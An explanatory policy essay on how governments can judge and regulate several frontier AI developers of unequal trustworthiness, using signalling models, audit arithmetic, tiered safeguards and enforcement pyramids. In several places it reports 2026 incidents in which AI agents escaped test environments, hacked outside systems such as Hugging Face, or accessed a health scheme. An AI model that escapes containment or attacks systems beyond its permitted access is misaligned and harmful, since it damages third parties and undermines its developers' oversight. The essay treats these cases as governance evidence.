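# How governments should respond to several frontier AI developers of differing trustworthiness at once

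## The problem, the actors and the basic terms

A frontier AI developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the highest current level of general capability. Several such developers are working at once, in more than one country, and governments do not trust them equally. Some are careful, some careless, some evasive, and some answer to a rival government. Each can see at least some of what happens to the others. How a government should respond to all of them at once is a question in AI governance, the field that studies the rules and institutions for steering AI.

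Which developers count as "frontier" developers can change as the technology advances. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which compares five American proposals for governing AI, applies the word to capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge". It analyses each proposal by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. It does not ask whom to govern or whether to treat them all alike, which a government with several developers must also decide.

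Some of the dangers are forecasts, and some have already occurred. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

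### Why several developers differ from one

A government with only one developer to oversee could assign all its inspectors to that company, and its threats and promises would concern no one else. With several developers, an inspector who spends a month at one can't inspect the others during that time. Enforcement capacity, meaning the number of breaches a government can investigate and punish in a given period, is also small. The US body that tests frontier models gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

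Developers also watch how the government treats their competitors. Suppose one company reports an accident at once and pays a heavy fine, while another hides a similar accident and pays nothing. The other developers learn to keep quiet about their own accidents.

Something similar is happening in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, and in December 2026 unnamed sources told Bloomberg they expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said other companies had also had incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report such incidents, so staying silent is also risky, but only if someone finds out. What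 other developers learn from the case will depend on whether the Commission appears to punish the two companies for losing control or for admitting it.

Competition also links the developers. A company that holds a model back for three more months of testing can lose customers and investors to one that does not. A rule that binds only one developer therefore helps its competitors, and if all the developers in one country slow down, a developer under a rival government may catch up. This is a reason for rules that apply widely, but companies also use it to argue against any rule at all, so a government has to work out whether a company making the argument wants wider rules or none.

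A government dealing with several developers has the advantage of being able to compare them. If a company claims that nobody could run a certain test in time and its competitor already runs it, the government can see that the claim is false. Common deadlines also make it easy to see which companies are late. In September 2026 leading American developers signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. They have since undertaken to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge compliance, iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

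### Whom a government can reach

A government can act directly on domestic companies because their offices, staff and bank accounts are in the country, its courts have authority over them, and it is often their customer.

A government can regulate foreign companies only where they do business. The EU is the clearest example, since it regulates American developers that operate in its market. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine rises with worldwide sales.

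That reach is weaker over research done before a product is sold. The agents escaped during tests, before any sale, and the AI Act contains exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act extends. Where it doesn't apply, the EU has to go through the US government, and Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

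A government has almost no direct control over state-backed projects in a rival country. It can ask the rival government to restrain them, or restrict what its own companies sell to them. It can sometimes also examine their models without permission. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model, and the US testing body assessed it. NIST lists the assessment on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The assessment informed American officials about the model but gave them no control over the company. A government could also take preventive action, meaning an attack or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, but this carries far greater risks than a fine.

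### What trustworthiness consists of

Trustworthiness is how far a government can rely on a developer, and it has three parts. Intentions are what the developer is trying to do, including whether it tells regulators the truth. Competence is whether it can do what it intends, such as run a sound test or protect its models from theft. Control is whether its AI systems stay within the limits it has set.

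A company can have one part of trustworthiness and lack another. OpenAI and Anthropic had both lost control of their agents, but both made their incidents public. That is some evidence of good intentions, though weaker than it looks because of the duty to report. ECO reports Virkkunen as saying that the companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. A government that asked only whether such a company was honest would miss this lack of control. The opposite combination is arguably worse, because a developer with bad intentions and excellent control can use obedient systems to do harm.

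Control is also hard to check from outside. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check whether the final booking is correct, so they miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

Four hypothetical developers make the differences concrete.

| Developer | Home | Intentions | Competence | Control over its systems |
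|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Domestic | Good | High | Good, with occasional failures |
| B | Domestic | Good | Patchy; it skips steps under time pressure | Weak |
| C | Domestic | Doubtful; it conceals problems | High | Unclear from outside |
| D | Rival country | Those of the government that backs it | High | Unclear from outside |

Real governments don't have this table. They see four developers that all claim to be A. Game theorists call an actor's hidden traits its type, which others have to infer from what the actor does. Cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody, reveals little about type because C can make the same statements as easily as A. A costly signal reveals more because it is an action that requires a sacrifice, which gives others a reason to believe what it conveys.

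### Threats, promises and safeguards

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. Assurance is a promise not to harm an actor that complies. A threat does not work without assurance, because it gives an actor no reason to comply if the actor expects the same harm either way.

Suppose company C would have to pay $10 million for a safety test. The fine for skipping it is $40 million, and the government catches half of those who skip. Skipping then costs $20 million on average, so C takes the test. Now suppose the government also fines 30 percent of the companies that did take the test, because its auditors make mistakes or because a minister wants to look tough. Complying now costs $22 million on average, made up of $10 million for the test and $12 million in expected fines, while skipping still costs $20 million, so C skips the test.

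In general, write *p* for the chance of a fine after a breach, *q* for the chance of a fine despite compliance, *F* for the fine and *c* for the cost of complying. A developer that weighs only these costs complies when

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *c*.

In the example, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to restore compliance. If *q* rises to equal *p*, no fine is large enough, because C faces the same punishment whatever it does. A government that keeps raising fines in response to disobedience, while leaving innocent companies exposed to punishment, should be lowering *q* instead.

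The threat and the promise both depend on credible commitment, a pledge that others believe its maker will keep. Secrecy makes such a commitment harder to establish. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September. Companies inside the talks may know the terms, but newcomers and foreign governments that have not read the framework cannot hold anyone to it.

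Deterrence is also aimed at states, in this case to protect the developers. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the most important security priority. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but the ranking came from the experts. This priority is particularly relevant to B, which may mean no harm but could still have a model stolen by D's backers.

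Calculations about fines assume that the company weighs the fine against what it would gain by breaking the rules. C probably does. B breaks rules because it is disorganised, so a larger fine may change little. That is a reason to use safeguards, which are measures that limit harm whatever the developer intends, such as security standards, independent tests or audits. Three American civil society groups took this idea furthest in a 2023 proposal that Narayanan and colleagues describe. They borrowed the name "zero trust" from cybersecurity, where it means verifying every user constantly instead of trusting some by default. Applying it to all four developers would spare a government much of the work of telling A from C, but the government would have to watch A as closely as C.

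### Instruments and public bodies

A government's main instruments are few:

- Procurement: it buys only from developers that meet its conditions.
- Licences: it requires permission before a developer trains or releases certain models.
- Tests: it examines a model's dangerous capabilities and protections, before or after release.
- Fines: it makes a breach cost money.
- Export controls: it forbids its own companies to sell chips or other key goods to certain foreign buyers.
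- Diplomacy: it bargains with the government that can reach a developer it cannot.

The first four work on A, B and C. For D, a government is mostly left with the last two, plus any tests it can run on models that D publishes.

Three public bodies come up throughout the debate:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the industry's main contact point in the federal government; it tests American models under voluntary agreements and assesses those of adversaries.
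- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading models before and after release and informs British and allied policymakers.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

CAISI was officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump ordered that the term "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence", as the White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers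 often provide versions with the protections reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model could do without them.

In November the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Later that month the center released a draft on evaluation methods for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft weakens the claim that publishing had stopped but doesn't fully rebut it, because the draft contains advice for testers, while Congress had asked about missing results for particular AI systems.

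The British AI Safety Institute (AISI) has more funding, which it puts at £66 million a year. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, it wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe, so a developer that advertises a British test as proof of safety is claiming more than AISI does.

Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). CAISI, in the home country of OpenAI and Anthropic, tests only with their consent, while the office that can force them to answer questions is in Brussels. A company like A will cooperate with all three bodies. A company like C has every reason to delay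 its answers to the EU AI Office while cooperating generously with the other two, since it can end their testing whenever it likes.

### Where the theory comes from

No single body of theory covers this situation, so an answer has to draw on four. Coercion theory, which grew out of the study of war and nuclear weapons, explains how threats and promises change what an opponent does. The economics of enforcement deals with how often to inspect and how much to fine when an authority cannot inspect everyone. Alliance theory deals with coalitions and why their members leave the burden to each other. A coalition here is a group of governments, companies or both that accept shared commitments. Writing on AI strategy covers what is specific to the technology, above all the fear that a lead in AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its preferred outcomes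 on all others and keep doing so.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is about groups of interacting AI systems, but two of the dangers it describes also arise among firms and states. Private information can lead to deception and conflict, and actors who cannot make credible commitments miss deals that would have helped them all. The paper notes that such factors are not specific to AI, but that the differences between AI systems and humans or corporations lead to different solutions, so its account of the dangers applies to governments and developers more safely than its solutions do.

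Each of the older theories also needs adjusting. Coercion theory usually deals with states on both sides, but a company, unlike a state, has shareholders, can move some of its work abroad, and can lose its best engineers if they resign. Enforcement economics assumes the regulator has jurisdiction over everyone it regulates, which is true of A, B and C but not D.

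## How a government can judge which developers to trust

The evidence that a developer is trustworthy runs roughly from weak to strong: statements, published safety policies, the record of kept and broken pledges, access for government testers, disclosure of incidents, and independent audits. The strength of each kind depends mainly on how hard it is for an untrustworthy developer to produce it, so the ranking isn't fixed, and a lenient audit can be weaker evidence than a pledge with a specific date.

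### Why some signals sort developers

Suppose a government offers a contract to any developer that delays its next model by three months for outside testing. Each month of delay costs $10 million in lost sales. Company A, which is careful, would have spent two of those months on its own tests anyway, so the condition delays it by only one month and it loses $10 million. Company C, which conceals problems, would have released the model at once, so it loses $30 million. If the contract is worth $20 million, A accepts and C refuses. Game theorists call this separating, because the government can tell the two apart by their choices.

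If the contract is worth $50 million, C accepts as well. Game theorists call that pooling: both types do the same thing, and the government learns nothing about which is which. Write *R* for the reward, *a* for what the signal costs a trustworthy developer and *u* for what it costs an untrustworthy one. The signal separates them only when

*a* < *R* < *u*.

A signal separates trustworthy developers from untrustworthy ones only if the untrustworthy find it too burdensome to copy. A signal that is equally burdensome for both can't distinguish them, however great the burden. A government can also make a good signal useless by rewarding it so generously that untrustworthy developers find it worth copying.

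Pooling can still be useful. In the $50 million case, C's model gets three months of testing that C would otherwise have skipped. A government that wants to find out which developers are careful should keep the reward modest, while one that mainly wants every model tested should raise the reward or make the test compulsory.

### Statements and published policies

A government can learn little from general promises to be safe, because an untrustworthy developer can make them as easily as a trustworthy one. The voluntary accord of September 2026 is little better. The Associated Press reported that Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

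A published safety policy is somewhat better evidence, because outsiders can later compare the company's conduct with the conditions it sets out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, by which time twenty had agreed to publish one. All twelve policies cover protections for released models, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. Only eight set conditions for halting a model's development. xAI's policy, for example, had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. Only seven say the company intends to test for a model's full capabilities, and without such tests a company can underestimate how dangerous the model is.

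A policy's omissions are therefore more informative than its existence. California's Senate Bill 53 has made the existence of a policy even less informative by requiring every large frontier developer to publish one. But the law also requires developers to comply with what they publish, so an empty promise now carries a legal risk.

### The record of kept and broken pledges

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far each company could show that it had kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. The promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it, became three indicators: cybersecurity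 practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access.

A company earned a point only if the researchers found public documents from the company itself, dated 2024 or earlier. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The scores ranged from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. The average was 53 percent.

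The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Only the lower one fits the other figures, because three companies earned two of the three points and the other two that scored can have earned only one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34 percent. The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many companies got those points because they don't make models that generate either.

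The study measures disclosure, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing proof. This matters most for security. A company has good reason to keep quiet about its security whether it is protecting strong defences or hiding weak ones, so public silence doesn't show which it has. A government can get around this by asking for the evidence in confidence, which outside researchers usually cannot do.

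The commitments were also vague enough to be easy to satisfy. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company has reached it.

One of Anthropic's later goals comes close to that standard. In February 2026 the company committed to building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its protections against biological and chemical weapons, and to making it at least as good as all the outsiders it pays for the same work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed early, in October. Because it had a deadline and a measure of success, this goal is a better test of reliability than a promise to "advance AI safety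 research", one of the 2023 commitments, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

Companies sometimes report their own failures too. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (2026) lists lapses from the policy's first year, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that all of them posed minimal risk. Small admissions like these are mildly encouraging, but C could make them as well, since reporting a three-day delay does a company little harm and makes it look candid.

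### Access for government testers

When a developer lets government staff test an unreleased model, the government no longer has to rely on documents that the company wrote. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to such testing by CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Both later renegotiated their agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, bringing the number of participating companies to five.

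The agreements cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST says they also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from several agencies take part. This work gives the government evidence of what a model can do and how well its protections hold, which helps it judge the developer's competence and, to some extent, the developer's control. It reveals much less about the developer's intentions, because the company decides what to submit.

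The companies can withdraw because the agreements are not contracts and no law requires the tests, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. CAISI also cannot block a release. A company that found a dangerous capability in its own model could legally keep the model from CAISI and release it anyway, leaving the government without evidence when it most needs it.

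Signing an agreement with the government is weaker evidence of a company's trustworthiness than it used to be. In the scoring study, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their 2024 agreements. By May 2026 several draft bills would have made testing compulsory, and The Next Web suggests that the companies signed partly to show cooperation before Congress could force it on them. In the terms used above, *R* had risen, and all five companies now sent a signal that only two had sent before. Once the companies have signed, a government can still distinguish them by how early they hand over a model, whether they remove its protections when testers ask, and whether they fix the problems testers find.

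Politics can distort this evidence too. The US government had asked American developers not to give Britain's AISI new models before release, but dropped the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A developer that kept a model from AISI before then may have been evasive or may have been following its government's request.

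The independence of the testers is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials have been reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the closer tie could bring CAISI more money and influence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move there, and a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If politicians can influence the results, a good result for a company they favour is weaker evidence than the same result from an independent body.

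A government can also mistake obedience for trustworthiness. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports, and Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI during the dispute. The company put government business at risk by refusing, which suggests that it meant the limits it had announced, whether or not those limits were right. A military may reasonably decide that it cannot rely on such a supplier for its own purposes, but a safety regulator cannot infer from that decision whether the company's systems stay under control.

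### What accidents reveal

A good record on public commitments at the end of 2024 was a poor guide to how well a company would control its models in 2026. That year, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside systems during tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. All four companies are among the six highest scorers in the study of White House commitments. This doesn't mean that openness leads to accidents, because the four build some of the most capable models, and a company with poor monitoring might never notice that its model had escaped.

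For Anthropic, Meta and Google, the entry into outside systems is mainly evidence about control, but also about competence, because a company that tests a dangerous model has to keep the test from reaching other people's computers. It is weak evidence about intentions, since honest and dishonest companies would both rather avoid such an accident. The company's later actions are better evidence of its intentions.

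By September Anthropic had revealed a fourth AI hacking incident, according to CBS News. That could mean that it controls its AI less well than its competitors do, or that it looks harder for failures and reports more of them. One developer might have ten escapes in a year, notice eight and report all eight, while another has twenty, notices three and reports two. A government that trusted the developer with fewer reports would choose the one with twice as many escapes. A fairer measure is the share of known incidents that the company reported before anyone else found them, which rewards a company for looking. This measure still leaves out escapes that nobody noticed.

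OpenAI's late report of the access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, raises a question about intentions as well as control. A government can narrow down the cause of the delay by asking when the access happened, when anyone at the company first knew of it, and when the company reported it. A long gap between access and discovery points to weak monitoring, so it counts against competence and control. A long gap between discovery and report counts against intentions, unless the company can show that it needed the time to establish what had happened. Separating the two gaps helps a government avoid punishing poor monitoring as concealment, without encouraging evasive companies to plead confusion.

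### How much an audit should change a government's mind

An independent audit is potentially the strongest evidence because someone other than the company looks for faults and judges what they mean. Its strength in practice depends on how often an untrustworthy company would pass.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a developer is trustworthy. Trustworthy developers pass the audit 95 percent of the time, and untrustworthy ones 60 percent of the time. Of 1,000 such developers, 700 are trustworthy and 665 of those pass. The other 300 are untrustworthy and 180 of those pass. So 665 of the 845 that pass are trustworthy, or about 79 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

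(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 0.79.

A pass therefore raises the probability that a developer is trustworthy by only nine percentage points. A failure cuts it to about 23 percent, because only 35 of the 155 developers that fail are trustworthy. Failure is much stronger evidence because an untrustworthy developer is eight times as likely to fail as a trustworthy one, while a trustworthy developer is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as an untrustworthy one. Still, the 35 trustworthy developers that fail are a reason to investigate a failure before punishing the developer.

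The result also depends on how much the government trusted each developer beforehand. If it trusted A at 90 percent and C at 30 percent, the same pass would raise A to 93 percent and C to 40 percent. A government shouldn't treat two developers as equally safe just because they hold the same certificate.

Making the audit harder for untrustworthy developers to pass helps far more than making it easier for trustworthy ones. Even if every trustworthy developer passed, a pass would raise the government's confidence that a developer is trustworthy only to about 80 percent, because 60 percent of untrustworthy developers would pass too. If only 10 percent of untrustworthy developers passed, that confidence would rise to 96 percent.

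| Audit | Trustworthy developers that pass | Untrustworthy developers that pass | Trust after a pass, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95% | 60% | 79% |
| Stricter audit | 95% | 10% | 96% |
| Developer may try three auditors and publish only a pass | Over 99% | 94% | 71% |

The last row shows what happens if a developer can choose among results. An untrustworthy developer fails one audit 40 percent of the time, but would fail three unrelated audits in a row only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). It can nearly always find a pass to publish, so a published pass is almost no evidence that the developer is trustworthy. This is a practical concern because, as the Associated Press noted, companies can currently limit the access of the outside evaluators they invite and dispense with their evaluations. To make a pass informative, a government would have to choose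 the auditor itself or require companies to report every audit they start.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules that would remove some of that discretion. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the plan, which calls for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, evaluators embedded in the companies, and regulators with the power to block a release. The rules would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, but until a legislature adopts something like them, the company gives up little by proposing them.

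Auditors also have to say which part of trustworthiness they examined. An auditor who checks whether thieves could steal a model's weights learns about the company's competence, so a government should not treat a good result as evidence that the company is honest.

### When a developer's type changes

All of this evidence concerns the past, and a company can change. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned several stricter ones it had planned into recommendations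 for the whole industry, which it would adopt if other companies did or if it had a clear lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had found the capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the planned safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

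Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, find this argument largely convincing. They report that another reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A regulator that copied the old policy into law would give every developer the same incentive, unless someone other than the developer decided when a model had crossed a threshold.

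Whether Anthropic broke its word is disputed. Many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no company's safety commitments are worth anything. But the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. At first it covered only extreme emergencies, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments had always been conditional in principle, but that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding. Both points seem right. A government that had read the footnote would have been less surprised, but would still have had reason to trust the company less for leaving the false impression uncorrected.

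Two explanations fit Anthropic's revision of its pledge, and they call for different government responses. If Anthropic's intentions changed, the government should watch the company more closely. If its intentions stayed the same but the pledge became harder to keep, the government should expect any company in the same position to do the same, and it can make such pledges easier to keep by binding competitors too. Anthropic's stated reasons support the second explanation, but a company whose intentions had worsened would give the same reasons.

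What a developer does after dropping a pledge helps a little in judging whether to trust it. In November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from that month to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) argues that control over a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which shows that a developer may delay a model even without a pledge to do so.

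Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of trustworthiness the more it cost the company. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. If investors reward a delay, a less careful company has a reason to announce one too. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. A forced decision is weak evidence of how trustworthy a developer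 is.

A developer's trustworthiness can change after an audit. Suppose that each year 15 percent of trustworthy developers stop being trustworthy, because of new owners, new competitors or the loss of key staff, and that none improve. The probability that the developer in our example is trustworthy, which rose from 70 to 79 percent when it passed its audit, would fall to 67 percent a year later, below where it started. A government should therefore repeat its checks on a schedule, and check sooner when something changes a developer's incentive to be honest, such as a stock market listing or a competitor's sudden lead.

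## Safeguards for every developer and extra ones for some

Even if a government repeats its checks, it will still trust some developers too much and others too little. It can limit the damage from these mistakes by requiring some safeguards of every developer and reserving others for developers that give it reason to worry. The choice for each safeguard depends on how burdensome it is, how much harm it prevents and how likely that harm is.

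### When a safeguard should cover everyone

Suppose a safeguard costs *c* and prevents a loss of *L* that would otherwise happen with some probability. On average it saves that probability multiplied by *L*, so it is worth having when

probability of the loss > *c* / *L*.

Suppose the loss *L* is 100. A safeguard that costs 2, such as a rule that no employee acting alone can copy a model's weights, is worthwhile whenever the chance of the loss is above 2 percent. A government can rarely be 98 percent sure that even a well-trusted company will avoid a serious theft or accident, so it should require this safeguard of everyone. If a safeguard costs 30, perhaps because it delays every release by months, the threshold is 30 percent, and the government should require it only of developers whose record suggests a risk that high.

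Take the developer that a government thought was 70 percent likely to be trustworthy before an audit. A pass would raise that probability to 79 percent, and a failure would lower it to 23 percent. Suppose a trustworthy developer has a 5 percent chance of causing the loss, because thefts and accidents can still happen there, and an untrustworthy one has a 40 percent chance. The audit result then changes the decision about the costly safeguard but not about the cheap one.

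| What the government knows | Chance of the loss | Safeguard costing 2 | Safeguard costing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is certainly trustworthy | 5% | Require | Don't require |
| It passed the audit | 12% | Require | Don't require |
| It has had no audit | 16% | Require | Don't require |
| It failed the audit | 32% | Require | Require |
| It is certainly untrustworthy | 40% | Require | Require |

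With these numbers, a developer's record matters only for safeguards that cost between 5 and 40. Safeguards that cost less are worth having even at a perfectly trustworthy developer, and those that cost more aren't worth having even at an untrustworthy one.

The thresholds also change with the technology. If a more capable model could cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for the safeguard costing 30 falls to 3 percent, and that safeguard should also apply to every developer. If a safeguard prevents only half of the losses, its threshold doubles. *c* should also include the cost of checking that a developer has adopted the safeguard.

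A company deciding for itself would use a higher threshold, because most of the loss would fall on other people. If it bore only 10 of the 100, it would pay for the cheap safeguard only when the chance of the loss exceeded 20 percent. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes the same gap between private and public losses in American industries. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and a site's owner would bear only part of the harm from an attack.

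### One floor, or several tiers

The simplest design is to set the same minimum safeguards for all developers. The EU's AI Act sets such a minimum for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every provider must document certain information, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). As with the "zero trust" proposal, officials don't have to judge any developer's character, and security is easier to afford when competitors have to pay for it too. But a shared minimum strict enough for the most dangerous developer may burden the others needlessly.

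A government can instead set tiers by capability or size, so that developers whose models could cause a larger *L* have more duties. Under the AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" (the potential for very widespread harm) must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

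California's Senate Bill 53 bases a developer's duties on both capability and size. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Only those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a safety policy. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, uses similar thresholds. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire an independent auditor.

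The *c*/*L* rule supports the computing threshold better than the revenue threshold. A start-up with little revenue may struggle to pay *c*, but thieves can do as much harm with its model as with the same model stolen from a large company. Exempting small companies from paperwork is reasonable, but a government would do better to help them pay for expensive protections against theft than to exempt them from those too. Mitch and colleagues note that US agencies already test the defences of some military contractors for free.

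Both thresholds also put careful company A and evasive company C in the same tier if their models and revenues are alike. Tiers based on conduct would separate them, which is useful because a developer's record affects how likely the loss is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, sends more inspectors to operators that report repeated or serious problems.

A government can also combine all three designs, as RAND's researchers do in a hypothetical law for frontier AI. Every developer would register its models and meet basic security standards. Developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations would also have to defend their models against foreign states and let government teams try to break in. Within each tier, developers with repeated incidents would get more inspections.

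### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known form of conduct-based regulation comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The pyramid narrows because the regulator should use the higher levels much less often than the lower ones.

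Suppose companies B and C both report an incident two weeks late. The regulator starts at the base with each, explaining the duty and asking what went wrong. B was disorganised. It accepts help and repairs its monitoring, so the regulator doesn't escalate. C sends an incomplete reply. The regulator warns it and sets a deadline, fines it when it misses the deadline, and then suspends its next release when inspectors find that it is still hiding records. If C opens its records and inspectors confirm that it has fixed the problem, the regulator moves it back down.

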